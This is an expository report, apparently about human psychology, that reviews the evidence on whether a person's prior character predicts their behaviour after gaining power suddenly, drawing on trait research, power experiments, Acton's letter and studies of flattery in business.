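# How Well Past Character Predicts Behavior After a Sudden Gain in Power

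## What it means for character to predict conduct under power

When voters, boards and parties choose a leader, they usually assume that a candidate who has been honest, fair and kind will probably stay that way in office. People have doubted this assumption since at least Plato, and Lord Acton put the doubt most famously when he wrote that power tends to corrupt. Psychologists, economists and historians have since tested parts of the assumption in laboratories, legislatures and the biographies of rulers. Whether it holds matters most when someone gains power quickly and other people cannot easily take it back, which is why the question has come up again over who will control advanced AI.

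Asking whether character predicts conduct under power raises two separate questions. One is whether better people remain better than others once they hold power, and the other is whether power makes everyone behave worse. The most honest of ten candidates could remain the most honest while all ten become less honest, so a voter who had ranked them perfectly would still end up with a worse leader than expected.

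### Power, character and track record

Power is the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues use a similar definition in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, and infer from it that power grows with the number of people under the holder and the number of options the holder has. A manager who can hire, fire and set pay for five hundred people has more power on both counts than one who can only approve or refuse leave for five. A monarch who must sign whatever parliament passes has very little power despite holding high office.

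A gain in power is sudden when it is large and happens over a short time, and the person has had little chance to practise using such power or be seen using it. A deputy who takes over when the leader dies unexpectedly is a clear example. A judge who rises through the courts over twenty years is not, because each post resembles the one before and colleagues can see how the judge handles it.

Character here means the lasting dispositions that affect how a person treats others, above all honesty, fairness and empathy. *Moral Character* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Bertram Malle and Philip Robbins, similarly defines it as a person's dispositions to think, feel and act morally. Cohen and Morse, in *Moral character*, divide it into a motive (consideration for other people's interests), an ability (self-regulation) and an element of identity. This division is useful because power could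 weaken one part without affecting another. For example, someone might still care about others but lose the habit of self-control.

People can't observe someone's character directly, only their track record, meaning their past conduct. That conduct depends partly on constraints, which are anything outside the person that deters or prevents misuse of power, such as courts, publicity or the need for other people's cooperation. A cashier who has never stolen from a till under a camera may be honest, or may only be afraid of getting caught.

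### Correlation and effect size

Psychologists usually express prediction as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means that the earlier score has no linear relationship with the later one, and an r of 1 means that it predicts the later one exactly. Correlations are easiest to read in standard deviations, which measure how widely people spread around the average. On a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average, and about 2.3% lie more than two below it. If honesty at thirty correlates at 0.3 with conduct in office at fifty, a person one standard deviation above average in honesty should, on average, behave 0.3 standard deviations better than the average officeholder.

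An effect size in standard deviations instead measures the distance between two averages. If people with power behave half a standard deviation worse, on average, than people without it, the effect size is 0.5. The average powerholder then behaves as well as someone at about the 31st percentile of people without power.

The correlation (r) between past character and conduct under power can't be inferred from the average change in conduct, or vice versa. If power lowered everyone's conduct by the same amount, r could still be 1. Researchers who follow people over time call these rank-order and mean-level stability, two of the five kinds of stability that *Stability of Behavior, Implications for Research* (2015) sets out. For power, this report calls them ranking (the order of people from better to worse conduct) and shift (the average change in conduct that power produces).

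Comparing powerful people with everyone else isn't enough to measure how power changes behavior because, as Bendahan and colleagues point out, people who are already corrupt may be the ones who seek power. A difference that existed beforehand and helped those people rise is a selection effect, which observers can easily mistake for an effect of power. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning power themselves.

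### The dispute over whether traits predict behavior

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether traits such as honesty predict anything. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. According to *Moral Character*, a child's honesty in one situation correlated with their honesty in another at only around 0.20. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes similarly weak consistency in a study by Theodore Newcomb, who tracked how outgoing 51 boys were across 21 situations at a summer camp and found an average correlation of about 0.14.

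Walter Mischel had turned such results into a general challenge in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Funder's *Persons, behaviors and situations* (2009) reports that Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers repeatedly found between a trait measured by questionnaire and behavior measured by some other means. Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to 0.40. Meanwhile, social psychologists were demonstrating how strongly situations could influence behavior. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, 65% of participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions up to what they believed was a lethal electric shock. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris later argued from findings like these that most people lack broad virtues such as compassion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to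 Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs their argument and the many replies to it.

One reply, from Funder, is that correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 are about as large as the effects in some of the famous situation experiments, and are enough to get 65 to 70% of either/or predictions right, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Such correlations sound negligible because a trait that correlates at 0.3 with behavior accounts for only 9% of the variation in it (0.3 squared). The 65 to 70% figure is a little generous for traits that follow a bell curve. Predicting only that people in the better half on character will be in the better half on conduct would be right closer to 60 to 63% of the time, which is still a real advantage for anyone who has to choose.

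In 1979, Seymour Epstein gave a different reply. He argued that a single act depends on mood, luck and passing circumstances, so it is a poor measure of a person and hard to predict, but averaging many acts cancels out these influences. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* reports that Epstein demonstrated this in several domains of behavior, where reliability rose with the number of occasions averaged. By a standard formula from test theory, if any two single acts correlate at 0.20, as in the honesty studies, the average of ten acts correlates with the average of ten others at about 0.71.

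By the same arithmetic, the average of ten past acts has a correlation of only 0.38 with one further act, and adding more past acts cannot raise it above 0.45. A long record might predict a leader's general manner across thousands of routine decisions in office rather well, but still be a weak guide to a single decisive one, such as whether to accept defeat in an election.

Newer studies have found moral behavior to be more consistent than Hartshorne and May did. In one that *Moral Character* describes, college students reported on their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days. Correlations between behavior at one moment and behavior later the same day ranged from 0.35 to 0.74, and correlations between the two halves of the study ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. These are self-reports, so they may partly reflect how people like to see themselves. A second team had coders classify snippets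 of recorded speech for things like empathy and blame, and the correlations were still above 0.47.

People also tend to be consistent in whether they cheat for gain, which is a harder test. In *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2024) gave 1,916 people three chances to lie for gain, up to three years apart, in tasks where nobody could prove that any one person had lied. The tasks varied, and so did the reward, which was money for some participants and avoiding tedious work for others. Dishonesty was strongly consistent in most cases. It was also associated with low Honesty-Humility, the trait in the six-factor HEXACO model of personality that covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed.

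The three occasions were deliberately alike in structure, though. *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of Doris's 2002 book *Lack of Character*, separates stability, which is behaving the same way when similar situations recur, from consistency, which is behaving the same way across widely different situations. Harman and Doris never disputed stability. Mischel's later work supports this distinction. At a camp for children with behavior problems, observers watched the children for many hours over several weeks. How aggressive a child was, compared with the other children, when peers teased him only weakly predicted how aggressive he was when adults warned him, but individuals behaved much more steadily within a given type of situation.

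Funder considers the debate long over, and he is right that traits exist. They predict average behavior well and single acts modestly, and they predict both best when the new situation resembles the old one.

### Weak situations

Power might nonetheless be a favorable setting for prediction. Mischel proposed in the 1970s that situations differ in strength. In a strong situation, such as a funeral, nearly everyone acts alike whatever their personality. In a weak one, such as an afternoon off, people are free to differ, and it is easy to tell the talkative from the shy. In *A Review and synthesis of situational strength in the organizational sciences*, Meyer, Dalal and Hermida sort the sources of strength into four kinds: constraints on what a person can do, the consequences of a choice, how clear others' expectations are, and how consistent those expectations are with one another.

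People with power have wide discretion and face fewer constraints. Bendahan and colleagues therefore reason that power puts people in a weak situation, where differences in character should matter more for what they do. One part of this reasoning, that behavior varies more in weak situations than in strong ones, now has good support, at least for cooperation. Earlier research had been inconclusive, but *Revisiting situational strength* (Li, Balliet and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in pooled data from 25,670 participants in social dilemmas, which are games in which each player can gain at the group's expense.

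In the doctoral thesis *Unlocking Personality*, Li found that strong situations do not always narrow the range of dishonest behavior, and may even widen the differences between people when they also offer a good opportunity to express the trait. For example, a large prize for lying raises the stakes for everyone but tempts only some people.

Wider differences in how powerholders behave also don't necessarily make their behavior predictable. The extra variation could come from their character, but it could equally come from their advisers, their enemies or the crises they happen to face.

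### A model of ranking and shift

A simple equation keeps the two issues apart:

**conduct under power = r × character score − shift + chance**

Every term is in standard deviations. The character score is how far above or below average a person stood before gaining power, on whatever measure is available. A conduct score of zero is what an average person would do in the position if power had no effect on conduct. The chance term covers everything else that makes people's conduct differ. Its standard deviation is the square root of 1 − r², which keeps the overall standard deviation of conduct at one.

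Suppose a committee picks the candidate with the best character from ten drawn at random from a bell curve. On average, that candidate's character is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation (r) between character and conduct under power is 0.3, the candidate's expected conduct is 0.3 × 1.54, or 0.46 standard deviations above average. The expected advantage in conduct is less than a third of the advantage in character, and extreme scores usually shrink like this when the correlation is low.

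People usually fear disastrous conduct, defined here as conduct more than two standard deviations below average, rather than a small drop in the average. A random person has a 2.3% chance of such conduct and the chosen candidate has about a 0.5% chance, so a weak predictor removes nearly four fifths of the risk. If power lowers everyone's conduct by 0.5 standard deviations, the risk rises to about 6.7% for a random person and about 2% for the chosen candidate. Choosing well still helps a great deal, but the committee faces roughly the same risk as if it had chosen at random and power had not lowered anyone's conduct.

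| Who gets the power | Expected conduct, no shift | Risk of disaster, no shift | Risk of disaster, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random person | 0 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Best of ten, r = 0.1 | +0.15 | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Best of ten, r = 0.3 | +0.46 | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Best of ten, r = 0.5 | +0.77 | 0.07% | 0.4% |

These numbers are illustrative. The equation assumes that conduct follows a bell curve even far out in the tail, where it may not, and that the shift is the same for everybody. It also assumes that power doesn't change the spread of conduct, which the work on weak situations gives some reason to doubt. If power widened that spread by a fifth and changed nothing else, a random person's risk of disaster would rise from 2.3% to 4.8%.

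The three main views about character and power differ over which part of the equation matters most. The first is that power reveals character, because r rises as constraints fall away and people's conduct then matches their earlier ranking more closely. The second is that power changes people, and that the shift is large and affects those with high scores too. The third is that the constraints on a powerholder affect how bad their conduct can get more than either their score or the shift does.

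### Why a sudden gain is the hard case

A track record shows how a person behaved under past conditions, and a sudden gain in power ends many of those conditions at once. When someone rises step by step, others can see how they behave with slightly more power each time, but someone who rises overnight provides no such evidence until they already have the power. The high correlations in recent research come from similar situations, and Isabel Thielmann, the lead author of the cheating study, warns in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* (2025) that one must always be careful about generalizing from one situation to another.

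Much of an ordinary good record is also weak evidence of character. Doris observes that friendly behavior where almost anyone would be friendly shows little about a person. Behavior is more informative in situations that make it difficult enough for people to differ, which Doris calls diagnostic. For example, never having taken a bribe is little evidence of an official's honesty if nobody in that office offers bribes. Mischel imagines two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies subordinates and is charming to superiors, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who had seen them only with their superiors would prefer the first, even though that is the person who would be dangerous with power.

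This also limits how much the argument from weak situations implies about prediction. Even if power does bring out character, people must judge by a record formed earlier, when constraints were strong and character was harder to see. Suppose that a track record correlates with true character at 0.4, that conduct under power correlates with true character at 0.7, and that the record and the conduct are related only through character. The record then correlates with the conduct at 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. If conduct under power reflected character perfectly, that correlation would still be only 0.4.

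## The view that power reveals character

The best-known statement of this view is a saying usually credited to Abraham Lincoln, that almost anyone can bear hardship, so the way to test a man's character is to give him power. Lincoln never said it. Snopes (2019), in *Did Lincoln Say, 'If You Want to Test a Man's Character, Give Him Power'?*, traced it to Robert Ingersoll, a popular orator introducing a lecture about Lincoln in Washington in January 1883. Ingersoll's printed version of 1895 also gives a reason: "It is easy for the weak to be gentle." Newspapers credited Ingersoll for decades, and writers began crediting Lincoln only in the 1930s.

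Ingersoll meant the line as praise for one man, Lincoln, who he said had held almost absolute power and misused it only by being too merciful. The Indiana Historical Bureau, in *The Gentlest Memory of Our World*, counts Ingersoll among those who made Lincoln into a myth, so the speech is weak evidence even about Lincoln.

Michelle Obama gave a modern version of this view at the 2012 Democratic convention, when she said that being president reveals who you are and doesn't change you. Matthew Hutson quotes her in Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) and agrees, concluding that nice people don't suddenly become tyrants. He advises judging people before they get power, by looking at what they have done and talking to those who know them well.

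Robert Caro, the biographer of Lyndon Johnson, argues in *The Passage of Power* (2012) that power always reveals character, whether or not it corrupts. His reason is less reassuring than Hutson's. People seeking power need others' support, so they hide any aims that might put supporters off, and they can stop hiding them once they have power. If Caro is right, the candidates with the most to hide are also the most careful about their records.

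Psychologists have mostly tested something closer to Hutson's version. They measure a disposition in people who have little reason to conceal it, give some of them power, and see whether the disposition guides their behavior.

### How power could release existing wishes

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) sets out the approach-inhibition theory, which is behind most of this research. The theory begins with how power changes a person's surroundings. Someone who controls what others need gets more rewards, such as money, praise and cooperation, and has less to fear from others' displeasure.

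Psychologists commonly distinguish two brain systems that respond to such surroundings. The behavioral approach system moves a person toward rewards and opportunities. The behavioral inhibition system makes a person stop and check when there are threats or possible punishment. Because power brings more rewards and fewer threats, Keltner and colleagues expect it to activate the approach system and make the inhibition system less active. The powerful person's mood improves, their attention turns to what they want, and they judge more quickly and automatically. They then act on wishes they would once have held back.

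For example, someone might always have found a colleague's presentations too long. While the two are equals, this person wants to interrupt, but also thinks of the colleague's annoyance and of needing the colleague's vote next month. After this person is promoted to head of department, the urge to interrupt is no stronger, but the reasons for resisting it hardly come to mind.

Psychologists call this weakening of restraint disinhibition. Hirsh, Galinsky and Zhong (2011) argue in *Drunk, Powerful, and in the Dark* that power, alcohol and anonymity all cause it in much the same way. In their model, a person usually has several possible responses in mind, and the conflict between them activates the inhibition system. Power makes the competing responses less noticeable by activating the approach system, alcohol by reducing available mental capacity, and anonymity by removing the worry about what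 others will think. Without a conflict to stop them, people do whatever is most prominent in their minds.

That response may be a good one. In Live Science's report on the theory, Galinsky gives the example of hearing a scream from a dark alley. Most people, even good ones, would hesitate to run in and help because they also think of the danger. On this model, less inhibition would make a person more likely to run in, or quicker to leave if that was their first thought.

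The theory explains how power could lead to both generosity and cruelty without giving people new desires. It also provides the most persuasive argument for the view that power reveals character, which is that someone may have behaved well only out of fear of the consequences, and power removes much of that fear.

Keltner and colleagues did not take one side, however. The eleventh of their paper's twelve propositions about power is that it makes social behavior more consistent and coherent. The view that power reveals character depends on this. The twelfth is that power makes socially inappropriate behavior more likely, which would be a change for the worse.

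Some experiments support the individual steps. In a 2011 experiment described by Nautilus, Michael Kraus, Serena Chen and Dacher Keltner asked people to remember a time when they had power or a time when they lacked it, and then to rate their own personality with their parents, at work and at a social gathering. Those who remembered having power gave more consistent ratings across the three settings and felt more authentic. Because people rated themselves, the experiment shows that power makes them see themselves as more consistent, but not whether they behave more consistently.

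In *From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003), people who had held power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack, and people who had been thinking about having power were more likely to move or switch off a fan that was blowing on them. In a third experiment, thinking about power made people more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether acting helped the group or harmed it. These results are consistent with disinhibition, but they don't show that the kinder participants were the ones who helped.

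### Experiments that measured character first

A direct test has to measure people's dispositions before giving power to some of them at random. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) did this in three studies, reported in *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power*. They compared people with a communal orientation, who respond to others' needs without keeping count, with people with an exchange orientation, who expect favors to balance out. They predicted that power would bring social responsibility to mind for the communal group and self-interest for the exchange group.

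The first study used words to bring power to mind without participants noticing. The other two used cues in the room, such as whether a participant sat in a professor's chair or in the visitor's chair across the desk. In one test, participants divided a set of tasks with a partner. Cues of power led exchange-oriented people to leave more of the work to the partner and communal people to take on more themselves.

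Power improved the conduct of one group and worsened that of the exchange group, which is a stronger result than the "reveals" view requires. For that view, the gap between the groups only had to widen, and this could have happened with everyone becoming more selfish, as long as the exchange group changed more. A researcher who ignored orientation and averaged everyone together might have concluded that power had very little effect.

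In a 2006 experiment by Eric van Dijk and David De Cremer, which Nautilus also describes, Dutch students in groups of four could each take tokens from a shared pool of 400. The experimenters doubled whatever was left and divided it equally, so a student who took one token gained half a token overall, while the other three each lost half a token. The experimenters told some students that they were the group's leader and others that they were followers. Being leader made competitive and individualistic students take more, and they reported feeling more entitled to it, but it made no difference to cooperative students.

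Here the ranking stayed the same and the gap grew, but nobody improved. The average leader therefore took more than the average follower, and the increase came from people who were already more selfish. So a shift in the average can result from power revealing character. A simple model in which everyone's conduct worsens by the same amount would then underestimate how well the best candidates behave and overestimate how well the worst do.

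Other experiments, on people who see being moral as central to who they are, have found a similar split. All of these experiments involve small stakes and power that lasts for minutes, and reminding someone of power is not the same as giving it to them. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2013) warns that participants in many power experiments may guess what the researchers expect and act accordingly. That would not easily explain Chen and colleagues' results, since the two groups would have had to guess opposite things. It could still explain part of them if communal and exchange-oriented people have different ideas of how a person in charge should act, and each group followed its own idea.

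### Average effects and existing traits

The largest test of the approach-inhibition theory is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. In *The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2025), Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants. They tested whether power goes with more automatic thinking, positive emotion, disinhibited behavior and attention to rewards, and with less controlled thinking, negative emotion, inhibited behavior and attention to threats.

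The results largely supported the theory. Power was more strongly associated with the approach outcomes than with the inhibition outcomes, so it seems to increase approach more than it reduces inhibition. Attention, thought and emotion all helped to explain the link between power and behavior, and emotion explained most of it. The department head in the earlier example may interrupt mainly because being in charge feels good, and less because the objections have faded.

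Sabey went further when describing the work in *Why power makes people bolder*, an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business. He compared power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there", and advised companies to choose people with good tendencies because power would enhance those too. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the article's evidence, which is that power goes, on average, with more helping and speaking up, and also with more aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

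Such averages cannot show whether power magnifies character, because two different patterns could produce them. Power might make every person 0.2 standard deviations more helpful and also 0.2 more aggressive, which would leave the differences between people unchanged. Or suppose that half of people are kind and half are not, and that power makes only the kind half more helpful and only the other half more aggressive, by 0.4 each. Both averages would again rise by 0.2, but in this case power would have magnified character. Telling the two patterns apart takes experiments like Chen and colleagues', in which researchers measured character beforehand.

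### Holding power and feeling powerful

A second meta-analysis, *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), pooled 261 effects from 154 papers in Chinese and English. After correction for measurement error, power correlated at 0.20 with approach behavior and at −0.14 with inhibited behavior. The correlation was almost the same for acceptable approach behavior, such as speaking up, innovating and sharing knowledge (0.21), as for harmful approach behavior, such as dishonesty, aggression and corruption (0.19).

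In an experiment with equal numbers of powerful and powerless people, a correlation of 0.19 would mean a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in harmful behavior, close to the shift of 0.5 in the earlier committee example. This is probably too high an estimate of the effect of power itself, because some of the pooled studies compare people who already differed in power, so selection effects may account for part of the difference.

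Wei and Jiao then distinguished holding power from feeling powerful, which other researchers often treat as the same thing. Holding power means having a rank or post that gives real control over resources, while feeling powerful means believing that one can influence others. The two correlated at only 0.42. Wei and Jiao classed laboratory role-play, exercises in remembering power, and questionnaires under feeling powerful, so much of what experimenters have learned about power is strictly about the feeling.

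| | Approach behavior | Inhibited behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Holding power | +0.09 (39 effects) | +0.09 (5 effects) |
| Feeling powerful | +0.23 (154 effects) | −0.16 (63 effects) |

People who felt powerful showed less restraint, as the theory predicts, but people who held power showed slightly more. Both may be true because position affects restraint in two ways. In Wei and Jiao's statistical model, holding a high position makes people feel more powerful, which lowers restraint by 0.09. This is outweighed by a second effect: among people who feel equally powerful, those in higher positions show more restraint, by 0.17.

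Wei and Jiao's explanation is that some people hold power without being aware of it and keep acting as cautiously as the powerless do. Alternatively, the duties, publicity and legal risks of high positions may restrain people whether or not they feel powerful. Either way, the finding is fragile. It depends on only five effects, as Wei and Jiao acknowledge, and they count helping, donating and other altruistic acts as inhibited behavior. Senior people might therefore appear more restrained partly because they help more.

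The effect of power on helping is unclear. According to the W. P. Carey article, Sabey's review links power with more helping. Wei and Jiao, however, found a correlation of −0.07 between power and altruistic behavior, with a margin of error that just included zero. An average near zero could mean that power makes some people more generous and others less so, or that it has hardly any effect on generosity.

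The results also varied widely from study to study. Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation between power and approach behavior ranges from −0.14 to 0.51 across the middle 80% of settings. National culture accounts for some of this variation. The link between feeling powerful and behaving boldly was stronger in countries with high "power distance", where people accept unequal power more readily. Their regression predicts a correlation about 0.16 higher in a country with China's power distance score of 80 than in one with the American score of 40. They suggest that powerful people in high power distance countries are freer to do as they like because fewer people question or supervise them.

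If power affects behavior mainly by making people feel powerful, the effect may be delayed in someone who gains power suddenly. A deputy who takes over when the leader dies might hold enormous power for months and still feel like a deputy. Restraint in those months would then be a poor sign of how the deputy will behave later.

### When the setting supplies the wish

Disinhibition theory seems to support the view that power reveals character, but it also raises a problem for that view. In Hirsh and colleagues' model, people act on whichever response is most prominent at the time, which may not be the one most typical of them. Announcing their paper, the Kellogg School of Management (2011) said that power can inspire both heroism and hedonism in the same person, depending on the context. If so, it is not obvious which behavior reveals the person's character.

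Guinote, Weick and Cai (2012), in *Does power magnify the expression of dispositions?*, tested this view in three experiments. They first measured participants' usual dispositions and then gave them more or less power, for example by making them a manager or an employee, or an adviser whose views on university policy would or would not count. Only some participants then encountered cues that brought an alternative to those dispositions to mind.

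Participants in the first experiment habitually noticed certain qualities in others, such as honesty or rudeness. They played a word game and then judged people from ambiguous descriptions, including one of a man who tells his friend that the friend smells. After a game with neutral words, participants with power relied more on the qualities they habitually noticed. If the game had included words for qualities they rarely considered, they used those instead. Participants with less power judged much the same way after either game.

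In the second experiment, participants wrote down charities they liked, and a week later chose which ones should get a donation. Those with power were more likely to name their favorites when the screen was blank. When given a list, they tended to pick other organizations from it, while the list had little effect on those without power. In the third experiment, which is closest to the question of character, participants whom the researchers had identified as selfish or cooperative divided valuable tokens between themselves and others. Without a cue, selfish powerholders kept the tokens and cooperative ones shared them, but cues for the opposite behavior removed this pattern.

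Guinote and colleagues explain all three results by saying that power makes people rely more on whatever comes easily to mind. That is often a lifelong habit, but it can also be something they have just read. *Being in Power Does Not Always Magnify Personality*, the Association for Psychological Science's report on the study, adds Guinote's explanation that powerholders have to decide quickly and so often think automatically.

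This objection is serious but limited. Power did bring out people's dispositions when nothing in the setting suggested an alternative, as the "reveals" view predicts. When the setting did suggest one, powerful people acted no more in line with their dispositions than powerless people did. Power therefore didn't make character a better predictor in those settings, but this doesn't imply that character stopped mattering. The charity experiment is more worrying, because a mere list seems to have swayed powerful people more than anyone else.

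The objection also rests on the same kind of evidence as the view it challenges. Guinote and colleagues used word games and similar cues to change what people had in mind, and Chen and colleagues used such cues to make people think of power. Anyone who distrusts these methods should discount both sets of results. The "reveals" view would then rely more on experiments that gave people an actual role, such as the one with the shared pool of tokens.

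Outside the laboratory, how powerful people behave depends a lot on who controls the setting. Guinote concludes that organizations can influence powerful people through the culture and the tasks around them, which is plausible for a manager who joins an established firm. But a founder or an autocrat can choose advisers, dismiss critics and decide which problems to deal with. The cues around such a person would increasingly reflect their own choices, and so their character. In the first weeks after a sudden gain in power, though, the cues would still come mostly from the people who were already there.

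## The view that power changes people

The new head of department in the earlier example may not always have wanted to interrupt the colleague's presentations, as they must have if power only reveals character. If power changes people, the wish may have developed over a year of controlling the colleague's budget and hearing few objections from anyone, as the head came to believe that the colleague has little worth saying.

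This matters for choosing leaders because nobody can learn from a person's track record about a wish that person has not yet formed. The best case for the view starts from two conditions that help keep ordinary people decent. Most people depend on the goodwill of others, and others correct them when they are wrong, so they get used to taking other people seriously. Power weakens both conditions. An honest and kind person with nothing to hide could then get worse gradually, and might not notice because the people who used to point out their faults have stopped.

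### Acton's letter

Acton wrote "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" in a letter of 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who was writing a history of the papacy. The letter, which opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, is about how historians should judge the dead. Acton had reviewed Creighton's latest volumes and was appalled that they treated the later medieval popes, who had set up and run the Inquisition, as tolerant and enlightened. Creighton also wanted to give popes and kings the benefit of the doubt. Acton replied that any presumption should go against holders of power, "increasing as the power increases", because no court had held them to account and historians had to make up for that. The sentence about power corrupting comes immediately after this argument.

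Acton was mainly arguing about the burden of proof. His evidence was a list of rulers and the crimes they were said to have ordered, such as Elizabeth I asking a jailer to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. He did not compare how these rulers behaved before and after they gained power. He also thought many of them were bad to begin with. He wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, and that the corruption that comes with authority makes them worse. This implies both that bad people are more likely to become powerful and that power makes them worse, and his list can't separate the two effects.

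One part of Acton's claim is easier to test, which is that corruption increases with the amount of power. Experimenters can vary that.

### Contempt for subordinates

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis ran one of the first experiments on whether power changes people. MacLellan (2013) describes it in detail in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. Twenty-eight business students each supervised work remotely in a simulated job. Kipnis gave half of them formal powers, such as raising or cutting pay and transferring workers. The other half could influence workers only with words.

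Supervisors with formal powers relied on persuasion in just 32 of their 198 attempts to influence a worker (16%). The others relied on it every time, but they had nothing else to use, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. More interestingly, supervisors with formal powers rated the workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they thought the worker was worth. They were also much less likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, 35% said yes, compared with 79% of supervisors without formal powers.

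These results suggest how contempt could develop in a supervisor who wasn't selfish or unkind at the start. A supervisor who gets work done by offering raises and threatening deductions naturally concludes that the offers and threats were the reason it got done. The worker then seems to deserve little credit and not to be very interesting company.

The experiment had only fourteen students in each group, so the difference in willingness to meet the worker comes down to about six people. Supervisors who intervened often gave lower ratings, but they may have intervened more because they already thought the workers were poor. MacLellan searched for a published replication and wrote to experts in the field, but found none. In MacLellan's own pilot study, supervisors with formal powers used them in only one of sixteen attempts, and their ratings of subordinates did not obviously differ from those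 of supervisors without such powers. The pilot was too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but MacLellan's suggestion that managers have become less comfortable with open displays of power is plausible. If so, how much contempt power produces may depend on the workplace's norms.

### Moral reasoning

Power could also change how a person thinks about right and wrong without changing how they feel about others. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, tested this with real money, using a design that Bendahan and colleagues had developed to study corrupt leaders. They analyzed the decisions of 149 business students they had randomly assigned to lead other students in the room. Each leader had either one or three followers and could choose between either three or four ways of dividing the money.

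The default option gave the leader 220 points and each follower 190, with 100 points worth €5. A generous option cost the leader 10 points and gave everyone 210. A selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points and took 60 from the followers in total. Only some leaders had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers.

Leaders took an established test of moral reasoning after they had learned about their role but before they chose. In the test, people read dilemmas unrelated to the experiment, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain, and say which considerations matter most. The score is the share of weight they give to principles of justice and the common good rather than to self-interest, approval or existing rules.

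Leaders with three followers scored 6.6 points, or about half a standard deviation, lower than those with one. This is some of the best evidence that power changes people, because leaders had nothing to gain from how they answered the dilemmas. Disinhibition might explain why someone takes more money, but it doesn't easily explain why they would find justice less relevant to a patient's death.

However, the number of followers made no difference to how selfishly leaders behaved. What mattered for that was the number of options:

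| Leader's choice | Three options (76 leaders) | Four options (73 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 32% | 16% |
| Generous | 43% | 33% |
| Selfish | 25% | 29% |
| Very selfish | not available | 22% |

A quarter of leaders took money from their followers when they had three options, and half did when they had four. Acton would have predicted roughly this, but it could have happened without anyone changing. Some students who wouldn't bother to take an extra €2.50 at others' expense may always have been willing to do it for €7.50, in which case the larger prize only revealed that willingness. Having more options had no clear effect on moral reasoning, which fits that interpretation.

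The experiment found one effect on how leaders reasoned and another on what they did, but the evidence linking the two is weak. Giurge and colleagues report suggestive evidence that having more followers made leaders more selfish by making their reasoning less principled. That result came from an exploratory analysis and disappeared when they controlled for factors such as age and work experience. Someone could become less principled in discussing a hospital case and still pay their followers fairly.

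### Entitlement

Powerful people might also come to feel they deserve special treatment. In *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018) separated this sense of entitlement from grandiosity, the belief that one is better than others. They measured testosterone, a hormone associated with seeking and defending high rank, in participants' saliva. They then told each participant that he or she had the top score on a leadership test. Some participants learned that they would therefore be "Boss" of a group task, with the right to direct and evaluate the others and divide the prize money. The rest learned that everyone in the group would have equal control.

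While waiting for the task, which never took place, participants filled in questionnaires on narcissism and on their willingness to misuse power. The second included the statement that there is nothing wrong with occasionally taking credit for a subordinate's ideas. Among people with high testosterone for their sex, those expecting to be Boss scored higher on entitlement and were more willing to misuse power. Among people with low testosterone, expecting to be Boss made no difference to either. The promise of power did not raise grandiosity in either group, which is consistent with Kipnis's finding that power left supervisors' self-esteem unchanged.

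The evidence for entitlement is weaker than this summary suggests. The crucial test is whether power raised entitlement more in people with high testosterone than in those with low testosterone, and that difference was not statistically significant in the 192 people analyzed (p = 0.091, when the usual threshold is below 0.05). The equivalent test for willingness to misuse power was barely significant (p = 0.039). Power had no significant effect on entitlement across all participants. Participants only answered questions about misusing power, so the study did not measure actual misuse.

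If the finding holds up, it falls between two of the main views. Power would create a new attitude, but mainly in people with a measurable prior disposition, so testing people beforehand could help predict who changes. Mead and colleagues also point to a vicious circle, in which narcissists tend to rise to powerful positions and the positions then make some of them more narcissistic.

### Flattery and hubris syndrome

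One of the oldest explanations of how power changes people is that subordinates lie to the powerful. People who depend on a leader have good reason to praise the leader's ideas and delay bad news. A leader who hears mostly agreement may become overconfident simply by drawing sensible conclusions from inaccurate information. Laboratory experiments can't capture this process because they rarely last more than an hour or two.

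Some evidence for this comes from business. In *Set Up for a Fall* (2011), Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed chief executives of American companies and the managers and directors around them. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement had a higher opinion of their strategic judgment and were less likely to change strategy when the company did badly. The study followed real leaders, but the researchers could not assign flattery at random, so some of the difference may arise because vain executives attract more of it.

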